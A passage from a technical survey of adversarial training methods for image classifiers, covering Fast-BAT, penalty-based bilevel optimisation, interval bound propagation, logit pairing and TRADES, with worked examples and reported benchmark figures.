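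Following the total derivative of Fast-BAT's simplified problem exactly would require $r_2 = r_1$, but Zhang and colleagues set $r_2\eta$ to $0.1\,r_1$ to limit the error from multiplying two noisy derivatives. At 8/255 their step size $\eta$ is about 20, so the implicit term has about 1/200 of the weight that the chain rule gives it.

### What Fast-BAT achieves

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, kept the most robust checkpoint and averaged the results of ten runs. They attacked each network at the perturbation radius used to train it.

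| Training method | Natural accuracy, 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, 8/255 | Natural accuracy, 16/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, 16/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 7.7 min |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 25.1 min |
| PGD, 2 steps | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% | – |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 20.5 min |
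| PGD, 7 steps | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% | 121.5 min |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT is 3.3 points more robust than Fast-AT but has 2.4 points lower natural accuracy and takes nearly three times as long to train. At 16/255 it is better on both measures, and its natural accuracy varies far less between runs, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 0.25 points against 7.27 for Fast-AT. Seven-step PGD is still the most robust method at both radii, but it takes about six times as long to train as Fast-BAT. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, Fast-BAT was only slightly more robust than Fast-AT, with 44.64% accuracy against 43.43% under PGD at 2/255. Fast-BAT's CIFAR-10 results are no longer the best for low-compute training, since the ResNet-18 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* is about five points more robust at 8/255.

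It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the implicit gradient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the computed starting point $z$ with uniform random noise at 16/255, Fast-BAT also suffered catastrophic overfitting. Natural accuracy fell to 43.42%, close to Fast-AT's 44.15%, although the implicit term was still in the update. The extra attack step that produces $z$ evidently matters. It cannot be the whole explanation, because two-step PGD training does no better than Fast-AT at 8/255, although two-step PGD also differs from Fast-BAT in taking sign steps.

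Zhang and colleagues seem to have changed the attack step size along with $r_2$ in their sensitivity test for $r_2$, because three of its four results are identical to results they report for different step sizes. Training with $r_2 = 0$ and everything else unchanged would instead isolate the effect of the implicit term.

Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT's formulation is not strictly bi-level. In a bi-level programme, the attacker's best answer depends only on $\theta$, but in Fast-BAT it also depends on the starting point $z$, so the attacker's objective changes at each iteration. The objection is correct, but if $z$ is random and independent of the network, the formulation is easy to repair by treating $z$ as part of the data and averaging over it. This repair does not work for the version that performs best, where $z$ comes from the network's gradient and therefore changes with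 $\theta$, a dependence that the formula for the implicit gradient ignores.

### Treating the attack as a black box

Fast-BAT needs to know the attacker's objective. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) propose a method, LeGo-BiO, for a defender who sees only the perturbations that an attack returns. It changes one parameter $\theta_j$ by a small amount $s$, runs the attack again and measures how far the perturbation has moved. If $\bar\delta(\theta)$ is the attack's output and $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the estimated slope is

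$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j} + \frac{\bar\delta(\theta + s\, e_j) - \bar\delta(\theta)}{s} \cdot \nabla_\delta f.$$

The defender knows its own loss, so it computes both derivatives of $f$ exactly and estimates only the attacker's reaction. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 10/255. They used PGD as the hidden attack in training and a stronger 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts for evaluation.

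| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| Fast-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| Fast-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |

These figures are weak evidence for the estimated term. The attacker and the defender both use the cross-entropy in this experiment, so the term would be zero for an exact attack. PGD also depends on the network only through the signs of its gradients. From a fixed start, a tiny parameter change usually leaves PGD's output unchanged and occasionally changes a few values abruptly, but the convergence proof assumes that the output changes smoothly. LeGo-BiO's lead over Fast-AT could equally come from its attack or from its learning rate, which varied during training while the other methods kept theirs constant.

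Computation is a further obstacle, because updating every parameter once takes one attack run per parameter plus one more, or about 11 million runs for this network. Qiu and colleagues recommend the full method for problems with a moderate number of parameters. For large networks, they suggest updating a random subset of parameters at each step, but this variant still needs its own convergence analysis.

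### Penalising the attacker's shortfall

The penalty approach avoids the implicit gradient altogether. It treats $\delta$ as a second variable for the optimiser to choose and adds a cost when the choice is not the attacker's best:

$$\min_{\theta,\; \delta \in \mathcal S} \; f(\theta, \delta) + \gamma\,\big[V(\theta) - g(\theta, \delta)\big].$$

The bracket is the attacker's shortfall, the difference between the best gain available and the gain from $\delta$. It is never negative, and is zero only if $\delta$ is one of the attacker's best perturbations. Without the penalty, the optimiser would choose a harmless perturbation. As the penalty parameter $\gamma$ grows, it has to choose perturbations closer to the attacker's best. If several tie for best, it picks the one with the lowest loss for the defender, so this is the optimistic version of the problem.

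The value function $V(\theta)$ still contains a maximum, but its gradient involves neither $d\delta^*/d\theta$ nor second derivatives. The objective is equivalent to a min-max problem, with the minimum taken over $\theta$ and $\delta$ and the maximum over a separate attack.

When the attacker and defender share a loss, the penalty changes nothing. Substituting $f = g$ gives

$$g(\theta, \delta) + \gamma\,\big[V(\theta) - g(\theta, \delta)\big] = \gamma\, V(\theta) - (\gamma - 1)\, g(\theta, \delta).$$

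For $\gamma > 1$, the optimiser lowers this expression by making $g$ as large as possible. The largest value of $g$ is $V(\theta)$, which gives $\gamma V(\theta) - (\gamma - 1)V(\theta) = V(\theta)$. For $\gamma = 1$, the second term disappears and the result is again $V(\theta)$. Every $\gamma$ of at least 1 therefore gives the standard adversarial training objective.

A $\gamma$ below 1 changes the problem. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2 for the mildest perturbation and 1.0 for the worst. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalised loss is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ for the mildest perturbation and 1.0 for the worst, so minimising it selects the mildest. The objective is then the average of the lowest and highest losses. The penalty parameter $\gamma$ differs from the trade-off weight $\beta$ in objectives that add natural and robust losses, because raising $\gamma$ above 1 has no effect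 on the solution when the losses agree, whereas changing $\beta$ generally alters what the network learns.

If the losses differ, a finite $\gamma$ gives an approximation. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Value Functions*, use an example that makes the error easy to calculate. Written for an attacker who maximises, it is

$$f(\theta, \delta) = \theta^2 + 10\,\delta, \qquad g(\theta, \delta) = -(\delta - \theta + 1)^2.$$

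The attacker's best response is $\delta = \theta - 1$, so the defender's true objective is $\theta^2 + 10\theta - 10$, which is smallest at $\theta = -5$. With the penalty, the optimiser chooses $\delta = \theta - 1 - 5/\gamma$, and the penalised objective is $25/\gamma$ below the true one. Here the error is the same for every $\theta$, so the minimum stays at $\theta = -5$. More generally, Jiang and colleagues cite a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma$.

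The paper also studies an algorithm that needs less computation because it drops the gradient of the penalty when it updates $\theta$. In the example, this algorithm converges to $\theta = 0$ instead of −5, where the true objective is −10 instead of −35. The shortcut is reliable only when the defender's loss is nearly flat around the attacker's best answer. This condition is unlikely to hold for attacks on images, which often end at the boundary of the perturbation set, where the loss is still rising.

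### When penalty methods come with a guarantee

The bound that Jiang and colleagues cite relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For an attacker without limits on $\delta$, it requires a constant $\mu > 0$ such that

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_\delta\, g(\theta, \delta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big[V(\theta) - g(\theta, \delta)\big] \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

The gradient must be large enough to lead the attacker further up wherever the gain is below its maximum. The gain can have several equally high peaks but no lower ones where a search could get stuck. Jiang and colleagues also require the functions to be smooth and the condition to still hold when a small multiple of the defender's loss is added.

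Other methods allow limits on the perturbation but require the attacker's gain to be concave. Lu and Mei (2024), in *Solving bilevel optimization via sequential minimax optimization*, solve a series of min-max problems with steadily larger penalties. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, reduce the computation required under Slater's condition, which requires that some perturbation satisfy every limit with room to spare. They also cover gradients estimated from random batches, as do Nie, Li and Wen (2025) in *An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*. According to Shen and colleagues, the method of Nie, Li and Wen requires strong concavity, which guarantees a single best perturbation.

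| Method | Requirement on the attacker's gain | Limits on the perturbation | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | none | exact |
| Lu and Mei | concave | convex | exact |
| Shen and colleagues | concave | convex, with Slater's condition | exact, or estimated from batches |
| Nie and colleagues | strongly concave | convex | estimated from batches |

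The guarantees cover points that approximately satisfy the first-order optimality conditions, which need not be global optima. For a tolerance $\tau$, Lu and Mei bound the number of basic operations by a multiple of $\tau^{-7}$, and Shen and colleagues bound the number of gradient evaluations by a multiple of $\tau^{-4}$, both up to logarithmic factors. The second bound assumes exact gradients, and with estimated gradients $\tau^{-4}$ becomes $\tau^{-9}$.

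Attacks on neural networks do not generally meet these conditions because of the shape of the gain. Repeated PGD runs end at separate peaks of slightly different heights. At any lower peak inside the perturbation set, the gradient is zero while the shortfall is positive, which violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and rules out concavity. The limits on the perturbation cause no difficulty, since each colour value has its own interval and the set satisfies Slater's condition.

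An attacker who maximises cross-entropy has a non-concave objective even against a linear classifier, because that loss is convex in the input. The margin for a single wrong class is linear and therefore concave, but the largest margin over several wrong classes is convex. Brückner and Scheffer's spam models fit the concavity assumption much better, because their sender minimises a convex loss plus a squared distance. The simplified attacker in Fast-BAT also has a strongly concave gain, but only because the simplification removed the network's curvature.

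A developer could still apply a penalty without a guarantee, for example to BETA training, where the attacker maximises a margin and the defender minimises the cross-entropy. The main practical risk is an inaccurate estimate of the value function, because the penalty multiplies any error in it by $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ reduces the approximation error, but if $\gamma$ is 100 and the attack underestimates $V(\theta)$ by 0.05, the objective is off by 5, far more than a typical cross-entropy loss.

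### Interval bounds

An upper bound on the robust loss removes the attacker's search. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes one by tracking the range of values that each neuron could take. Each layer starts from intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$. A layer that computes $Wx + b$ turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both ends of each interval.

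Consider a two-class network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. Let $m = h_1 - 2h_2$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, so the prediction is correct when $m$ is positive. The unperturbed input is $x = 0.5$.

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $x$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
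| Range of $h_1$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Range of $h_2$ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lower bound on $m$ from IBP | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| True minimum of $m$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At a radius of 0.1, the positive lower bound proves that no perturbation changes the prediction. At 0.2, the network is still robust, but IBP cannot prove it. The bound combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which occurs at $x = 0.3$, with the highest value of $h_2$, which occurs at $x = 0.7$, even though no single input produces both. In a deep network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

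The verified loss is the cross-entropy computed from these pessimistic bounds. If $\overline M_j$ is an upper bound on the negative margin for wrong class $j$ over the whole perturbation set, then

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\big) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\overline M_j}\Big),$$

because the cross-entropy rises with every negative margin. In the example at radius 0.2, the robust loss is 0.644 and the verified loss is 0.854. An attack may fall well short of the robust loss. Between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 0.7$, $m$ is constant at 0.5, so PGD has no gradient to follow if it starts there, and it returns a loss of only 0.474.

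Verified training minimises a loss of this kind so that a verifier can later prove that as many predictions as possible are robust. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the verifier succeeds. It can never exceed robust accuracy and is often far lower than the accuracy measured with attacks. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) cites an ImageNet accuracy of 57.70% under attack at a radius of 4/255. The best verified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, on a reduced-size version of ImageNet and at a radius of only 1/255.

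Networks from ordinary adversarial training are hard to verify, even if they are robust. Training on the verified loss alone produces networks that are easy to verify but have poor natural accuracy.

### Mixing the attack loss with the verified loss

De Palma and colleagues define a family of losses between these extremes. A mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the loss is the cross-entropy on a perturbation found by an attack, to 1, where it is the verified loss. In between, the loss must rise continuously with $\alpha$ and stay between the two. They call such a family expressive and construct three simple ones:

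- CC-IBP mixes the logit differences from the attack with the bounds from IBP and then computes the cross-entropy.
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses themselves, $(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{verified}}$.
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the two losses.

In the two-neuron example at radius 0.2, suppose the attack gets stuck at a loss of 0.474. With $\alpha = 0.5$, CC-IBP gives 0.644, MTL-IBP 0.664 and Exp-IBP 0.636. All three are close to the true robust loss of 0.644, although none requires the exact worst perturbation. But the mixed loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. With $\alpha = 0.25$, MTL-IBP gives 0.569, which is below the robust loss.

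An older method, SABR, also belongs to this family. It runs the attack first and then applies IBP to a small box around the perturbed image, with the size of the box playing the role of $\alpha$. Some earlier verified training methods instead mixed the verified loss with the natural loss, gradually increasing the verified share to 1/2 or 1 early in training. De Palma and colleagues keep $\alpha$ constant throughout and usually generate the attack with a single FGSM step from a random start, so their training does not depend on a computationally heavy search.

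The value of $\alpha$ affects the balance between natural and verified accuracy. With $\alpha$ near 0, the loss is far below the robust loss and the network is hard to verify, even with exact methods. With $\alpha$ near 1, a verifier that uses little compute can verify more predictions, but natural accuracy falls. The best setting therefore depends on the verifier. Branch-and-bound verifiers, which split a problem into smaller cases until they can decide each one, can verify networks trained at a lower $\alpha$. A developer who relies on IBP alone needs a higher $\alpha$.

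With careful tuning, all three mixtures improved on the best published results for TinyImageNet and reduced-size ImageNet, in both natural and verified accuracy. Since all three formulas did well, De Palma and colleagues conclude that being able to tune the balance matters more than the exact form of the loss.

They also tested the common assumption that a good training loss should approximate the robust loss as closely as possible. For CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, a closer approximation did not necessarily give better results. This is plausible because the robust loss does not measure how easy a network is to verify. Two networks can have the same robust loss while IBP gives a tight bound for one and a loose bound for the other. A higher $\alpha$ favours the network with the tighter bound, even if the training loss then overstates the true risk.

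Earlier work on bounds similarly found that tighter bounds follow the robust loss more closely than IBP does but make the training problem harder to optimise. This is why many verified training methods still use loose bounds.

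## Weighted sums of natural and robust loss

The optimality penalty turns into a weighted sum of two losses if the defender can no longer choose the perturbation in it. Suppose the attacker and the defender share the cross-entropy. Write $L_{\text{nat}}$ for the natural loss and $L_{\text{rob}}$ for the robust loss, which is the value function in this case. Setting $\delta = 0$ in the penalised objective $g(\theta, \delta) + \gamma\,[V(\theta) - g(\theta, \delta)]$ gives

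$$L_{\text{nat}} + \gamma\,\big[L_{\text{rob}} - L_{\text{nat}}\big] = (1 - \gamma)\,L_{\text{nat}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{rob}}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the weighted loss is ordinary adversarial training, and between 0 and 1 it mixes the natural and robust losses. Above 1 the natural loss has a negative coefficient, so the objective rewards a network for having a higher loss on unperturbed images. Three hypothetical networks illustrate this effect.

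| Network | Natural loss | Robust loss | Objective, γ = 0.5 | Objective, γ = 1 | Objective, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Network A has the lowest objective at $\gamma = 0.5$, B at $\gamma = 1$ and C at $\gamma = 2$. C is worse than B on both losses, and its objective is the lowest at $\gamma = 2$ only because its two losses are close together.

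When the perturbation is free to vary, every $\gamma$ of at least 1 leads to the same solution. When the perturbation is fixed at zero, the bracket measures how far the attacker can raise the loss, and only changing the network can reduce it. The weight then reflects how much natural loss the defender will accept for a lower robust loss, whereas in an optimality penalty it only enforces the lower level.

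Papers usually write the sum as $L_{\text{nat}} + \beta L_{\text{rob}}$. For $\gamma$ below 1, dividing the mixture $(1-\gamma)L_{\text{nat}} + \gamma L_{\text{rob}}$ by $1-\gamma$ gives this form with $\beta = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so equal weights correspond to $\beta = 1$. Ordinary adversarial training is the limit as $\beta \to \infty$.

### Early mixtures

Weighted sums predate the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) weighted the natural loss and the loss on FGSM examples by one half each in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. This was their initial guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value.

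"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" addresses natural accuracy as much as robustness. On MNIST, training on a mixture of natural and adversarial loss reduced the test error of one network from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an average error of 0.78% with the mixture and 1.14% without it. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although a stronger attack would probably have found many more errors.

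Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that this kind of training ignores the attacker's reaction, because FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient. They tried perturbations that vary smoothly, such as a scaled gradient, but these improved natural accuracy much less. Eight years later, Fast-BAT returned to the idea of accounting for the attacker's reaction.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the mixture to ImageNet and made the weight explicit. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and multiplied the loss on those 16 by 0.3, so the adversarial images had about 23% of the total weight. Each image appeared in only one form, natural or adversarial, which takes less computation than using both. They report that this scheme worked better on ImageNet than replacing the whole batch.

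The attack took a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. At a radius of 16/255, accuracy under this attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while natural accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. An iterative version of the same attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so the small loss of natural accuracy came with almost no gain in robustness.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, accuracy on the attacked images reached 88.7% at a radius of 8/255, well above the natural accuracy of 76.6%. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, which is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. Catastrophic overfitting also produces higher accuracy under FGSM than without an attack.

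They advised developers to use attacks that do not need the true label. One such attack, taken from earlier work by Miyato and colleagues, maximises the difference between the network's predictions on the original and perturbed images. TRADES later built its robust term on that difference.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, restored the natural term that Mądry and colleagues had dropped. They report that an equal sum of natural and robust loss performed better than the min-max objective alone. This may be partly because they tested with short attacks, of at most ten steps on ImageNet. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), adding all the natural images to the adversarial ones raised an ImageNet network's accuracy from 52.5% to 56.2% under the weakest PGD attack, but lowered it from 39.2% to 20.9%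 under the strongest.

To this sum, Kannan and colleagues added a third term, which penalises the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version:

$$L_{\text{nat}} + L_{\text{rob}} + \beta\,\big\|f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x + \delta^*)\big\|_2^2.$$

They argued that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that both images belong to the same class, but not that the two images are more similar to each other than to other members of the class. On MNIST, any $\beta$ between about 0.2 and 1 worked. On a dataset of house numbers, values above 2 gave no benefit over adversarial training alone. On ImageNet at 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for the equal sum without pairing.

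In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet result with a stronger attack. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released network and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this finding but replied that their figures came from other, unreleased networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out two departures from the min-max objective. The defender minimises a loss on natural images, and the training attack aims at a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss on the true one. All weighted sums share the first departure, including ones that give robustness, so it cannot explain the failure. The second is a more likely cause, since a network can resist attacks aimed at one class and still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at others.

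In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) objected that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only a network trained without the robust loss, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. They trained networks with both methods on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 16/255, using 400-step PGD with 100 restarts. Pairing raised the accuracy of a network trained on half natural and half adversarial images from 7.3% to 10.5%. When all the training images were adversarial, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 6.4% with pairing. Pairing may help a little, but far less than the original results suggested.

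Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two random natural images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had an accuracy of 27.0% under a standard ten-step attack and 1.7% under the strong attack, which reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing to zero. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found many local peaks, which stop gradient-based attacks early without making the network more robust.

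### The decomposition behind TRADES

TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced, starts from the errors instead of the losses. An attacker can make a network wrong on an image in two ways. Either the network already misclassifies the image, so that no perturbation is necessary, or it classifies the image correctly but the image lies close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push it across. No image belongs to both groups, so

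$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}},$$

where $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error, $R_{\text{nat}}$ the natural error and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ the boundary error.

In the one-threshold example, with points at 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 and a radius of 0.15, thresholds of 0.55 and 0.70 both have a robust error of 25%. At 0.55 this is all boundary error, because the classifier gets all four points right but the attacker can push the one at 0.6 across the threshold. At 0.70 it is all natural error. A defender who cares only about robust error has no reason to prefer either threshold, unlike one who weights natural and boundary error differently.

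### The upper bound

Both parts are averages of 0-1 losses, so the next step is to bound each with a smooth loss. The theory covers two classes, with a score $f(x)$ and a calibrated surrogate $\phi$. Let $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ be the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach, $R_\phi(f)$ the average natural loss, and $R^*_\phi$ the lowest possible value of that loss. For every $\lambda > 0$, the theorem states that

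$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) \;+\; \mathbb E \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)\,f(x+\delta)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The first term on the right comes from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), who showed that for a calibrated loss, a classifier's excess natural error is bounded by a function $\psi^{-1}$ of its excess natural loss. For the hinge loss, $\psi^{-1}$ is the identity. For the logistic loss, it behaves roughly like a square root near zero, so a classifier with a small excess loss can have a much larger excess error.

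The second term bounds the boundary error in three moves. First, the proof counts every image near the boundary, including those the network already misclassifies, which can only increase the total. An image is near the boundary if some allowed perturbation changes the sign of the score, which makes the product $f(x)f(x+\delta)$ negative. Dividing by $\lambda$ does not alter the sign. Finally, $\phi$ is at least 1 for negative arguments, so its maximum is at least 1 for each of these images. (The printed theorem requires only $\phi(0) \ge 1$, which is not quite enough for the last move, but all the losses that the paper lists satisfy the stronger condition.)

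The label $y$ appears only in the natural term. The robust term compares the network's score on the perturbed input with its score on the original.

On the same four points, the score $f(x) = 10(x - 0.56)$ has a robust error of 25%. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, the natural term is 0.15 and the robust term is 0.57, so the bound is 0.72. The bound is 0.66 with $\lambda = 10$ and 1.50 with $\lambda = 0.1$, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. In the theorem, $\lambda$ changes the scale of the scores rather than weighting the robust term, and every value gives a valid bound.

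### How tight the bound is

The TRADES paper describes this as the tightest upper bound that holds for all distributions and classifiers. For any given excess error, the proof constructs a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ for which the two sides of the bound are nearly equal. However, this classifier has a negative score everywhere, so it has no decision boundary, the attacker cannot change any of its predictions, and all of its robust error is natural error. The robust term vanishes as $\lambda$ shrinks.

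The construction therefore shows only that the natural term is tight, which Bartlett and colleagues had already established for the case without an attacker. It does not show how closely the robust term follows the boundary error when that error is not zero.

The paper also tests the bound on MNIST, using a network trained with the hinge loss to distinguish ones from threes. The two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007 for each of four values of $\lambda$. This gap is small in absolute terms, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

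### The multi-class loss

For more than two classes, the usual TRADES objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right],$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities. The paper writes the weight as $1/\lambda$, and the documentation of its code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, writes it as $\beta$. The paper's own formula has a general multi-class loss in both places and names the cross-entropy as an example. Later work, such as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describes the robust term as the KL divergence. For the attacker the choice makes no difference, because the cross-entropy between $p(x)$ and $p(x+\delta)$ exceeds their KL divergence by an amount that does not depend on $\delta$. For the defender, using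 the cross-entropy would also reward confident natural predictions.

The KL term is closely related to the bracket in the derivation from the penalty. Let $p$ be the prediction on the original image and $q$ the prediction on the perturbed one. The perturbation raises the cross-entropy by $\log(p_y/q_y)$, where $y$ is the true class. The KL divergence averages the same logarithm over all classes, weighted by the network's own probabilities $p$. The two are nearly equal when the network is confident and right. If it is confident but wrong, the KL divergence measures how far the attacker can move the prediction away from the wrong class, so training makes the mistake more stable.

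In the earlier three-class example, an attacker moves the network's logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.4, 1.6, 0). This raises the cross-entropy by 0.50, while the KL divergence is 0.15. With $\beta = 6$, a common setting, the TRADES loss for this perturbation is $0.41 + 6 \times 0.15 \approx 1.30$.

With a weight $\beta$ above 1, the natural loss still has a coefficient of 1, so raising that loss never lowers the objective by itself. But a network that gives every image the same probabilities has a KL term of zero. Its natural loss with ten equally likely classes is 2.30, so a large enough $\beta$ would give this useless network a lower objective than any network whose predictions an attacker can change.

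### The training algorithm

One TRADES iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Start each attack at the original image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Take $K$ sign steps that increase the divergence between the predictions on the original and the perturbed image, projecting back into the perturbation set after each step.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the original images and add $\beta$ times the divergence at the perturbations found.
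5. Update the parameters with the gradient of this sum.

For CIFAR-10, the paper uses ten attack steps of size 0.007 within a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

The noise in the second step is essential because at $\delta = 0$ the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. A sign step from there would not move. An attack on the cross-entropy can start from the original image because that loss usually has a nonzero gradient there. The noise is tiny, about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale, and so is the gradient it produces. This does not matter much, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and takes a full step whatever its size.

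In the fifth step, the gradient passes through both predictions, so the robust term pulls the predictions on the original and perturbed images towards each other. Computing this term doesn't require labels, so a developer can use unlabelled images for it and keep the labelled ones for the natural term.

### From the theorem to the code

The algorithm departs from the theorem in several places, and the theorem's guarantee does not survive them:

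1. The objective leaves out $\psi^{-1}$. This is harmless for the hinge loss. For the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms, an excess natural loss of 0.01 is compatible with an excess error of almost 12 percentage points.
2. The parameter $\lambda$ moves from inside the loss to outside it, where $1/\lambda$ multiplies the robust term. With a multiplier below 1, even the two-class sum may fall below the quantity it should bound.
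3. The KL divergence replaces $\phi$ in the robust term. If a perturbation changes the probability of the true class from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, the prediction flips but the divergence is only 0.0008. No fixed multiple of it bounds the boundary error.
4. The theorem covers two classes, and the extension to more is a heuristic.
5. The bound needs the exact maximum over the perturbation set, while the code uses the result of ten PGD steps.
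6. The theorem concerns the whole data distribution, while the code minimises an average over training images.

The TRADES paper acknowledges the first change in a footnote and explains that $\lambda$ is meant to compensate approximately for the missing function. It describes both the multi-class extension and the approximate maximisation as heuristics.

A cruder guarantee still holds after the first four changes. If the network is not robust on an image, some allowed perturbation gives the true class a probability of at most one half. If its probability on the original image, $p_y$, is also below one half, the natural loss alone exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Otherwise, the largest KL divergence is at least the divergence between the two-class predictions $(p_y, 1 - p_y)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the sum of that divergence and the natural loss $-\ln p_y$ is at least 0.41 for any $p_y$.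 So if $\beta \ge 1$ and the attack finds the exact maximum, the robust error is at most the average TRADES loss divided by 0.41. An average loss of 0.04 would guarantee a robust error below 10%. The corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training divides the average loss by 0.69, so TRADES has no advantage in this guarantee.

The code also includes choices unrelated to the theorem. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists three. TRADES uses a weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) of 0.0002, starts its attack from Gaussian noise, and runs batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack. Rice and colleagues, whose version of PGD training matched TRADES once they added early stopping, used a weight decay of 0.0005, a uniform random start, and batch normalisation in training mode. If these settings differ, a comparison of TRADES with PGD training does not isolate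 the effect of the loss.

### MART

TRADES applies the same robust term to every image, including those the network misclassifies. Wang, Zou and colleagues asked whether such images need different treatment in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, then selected the 13% of training images that the trained network misclassified without an attack and an equally large group that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of the groups differently each time.

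Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed reduced the final robustness drastically, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made little difference. Adding a KL term to the loss for misclassified images improved robustness considerably, and more than adding it for correctly classified ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that for misclassified images the defender's loss matters more than the strength of the attack. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of being misclassified from that of being difficult. Images that a trained network still gets wrong are probably close to a decision boundary or unusual for their class, and images that it barely classifies correctly might have behaved in much the same way.

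Their method, MART (for "misclassification aware adversarial training"), uses the loss

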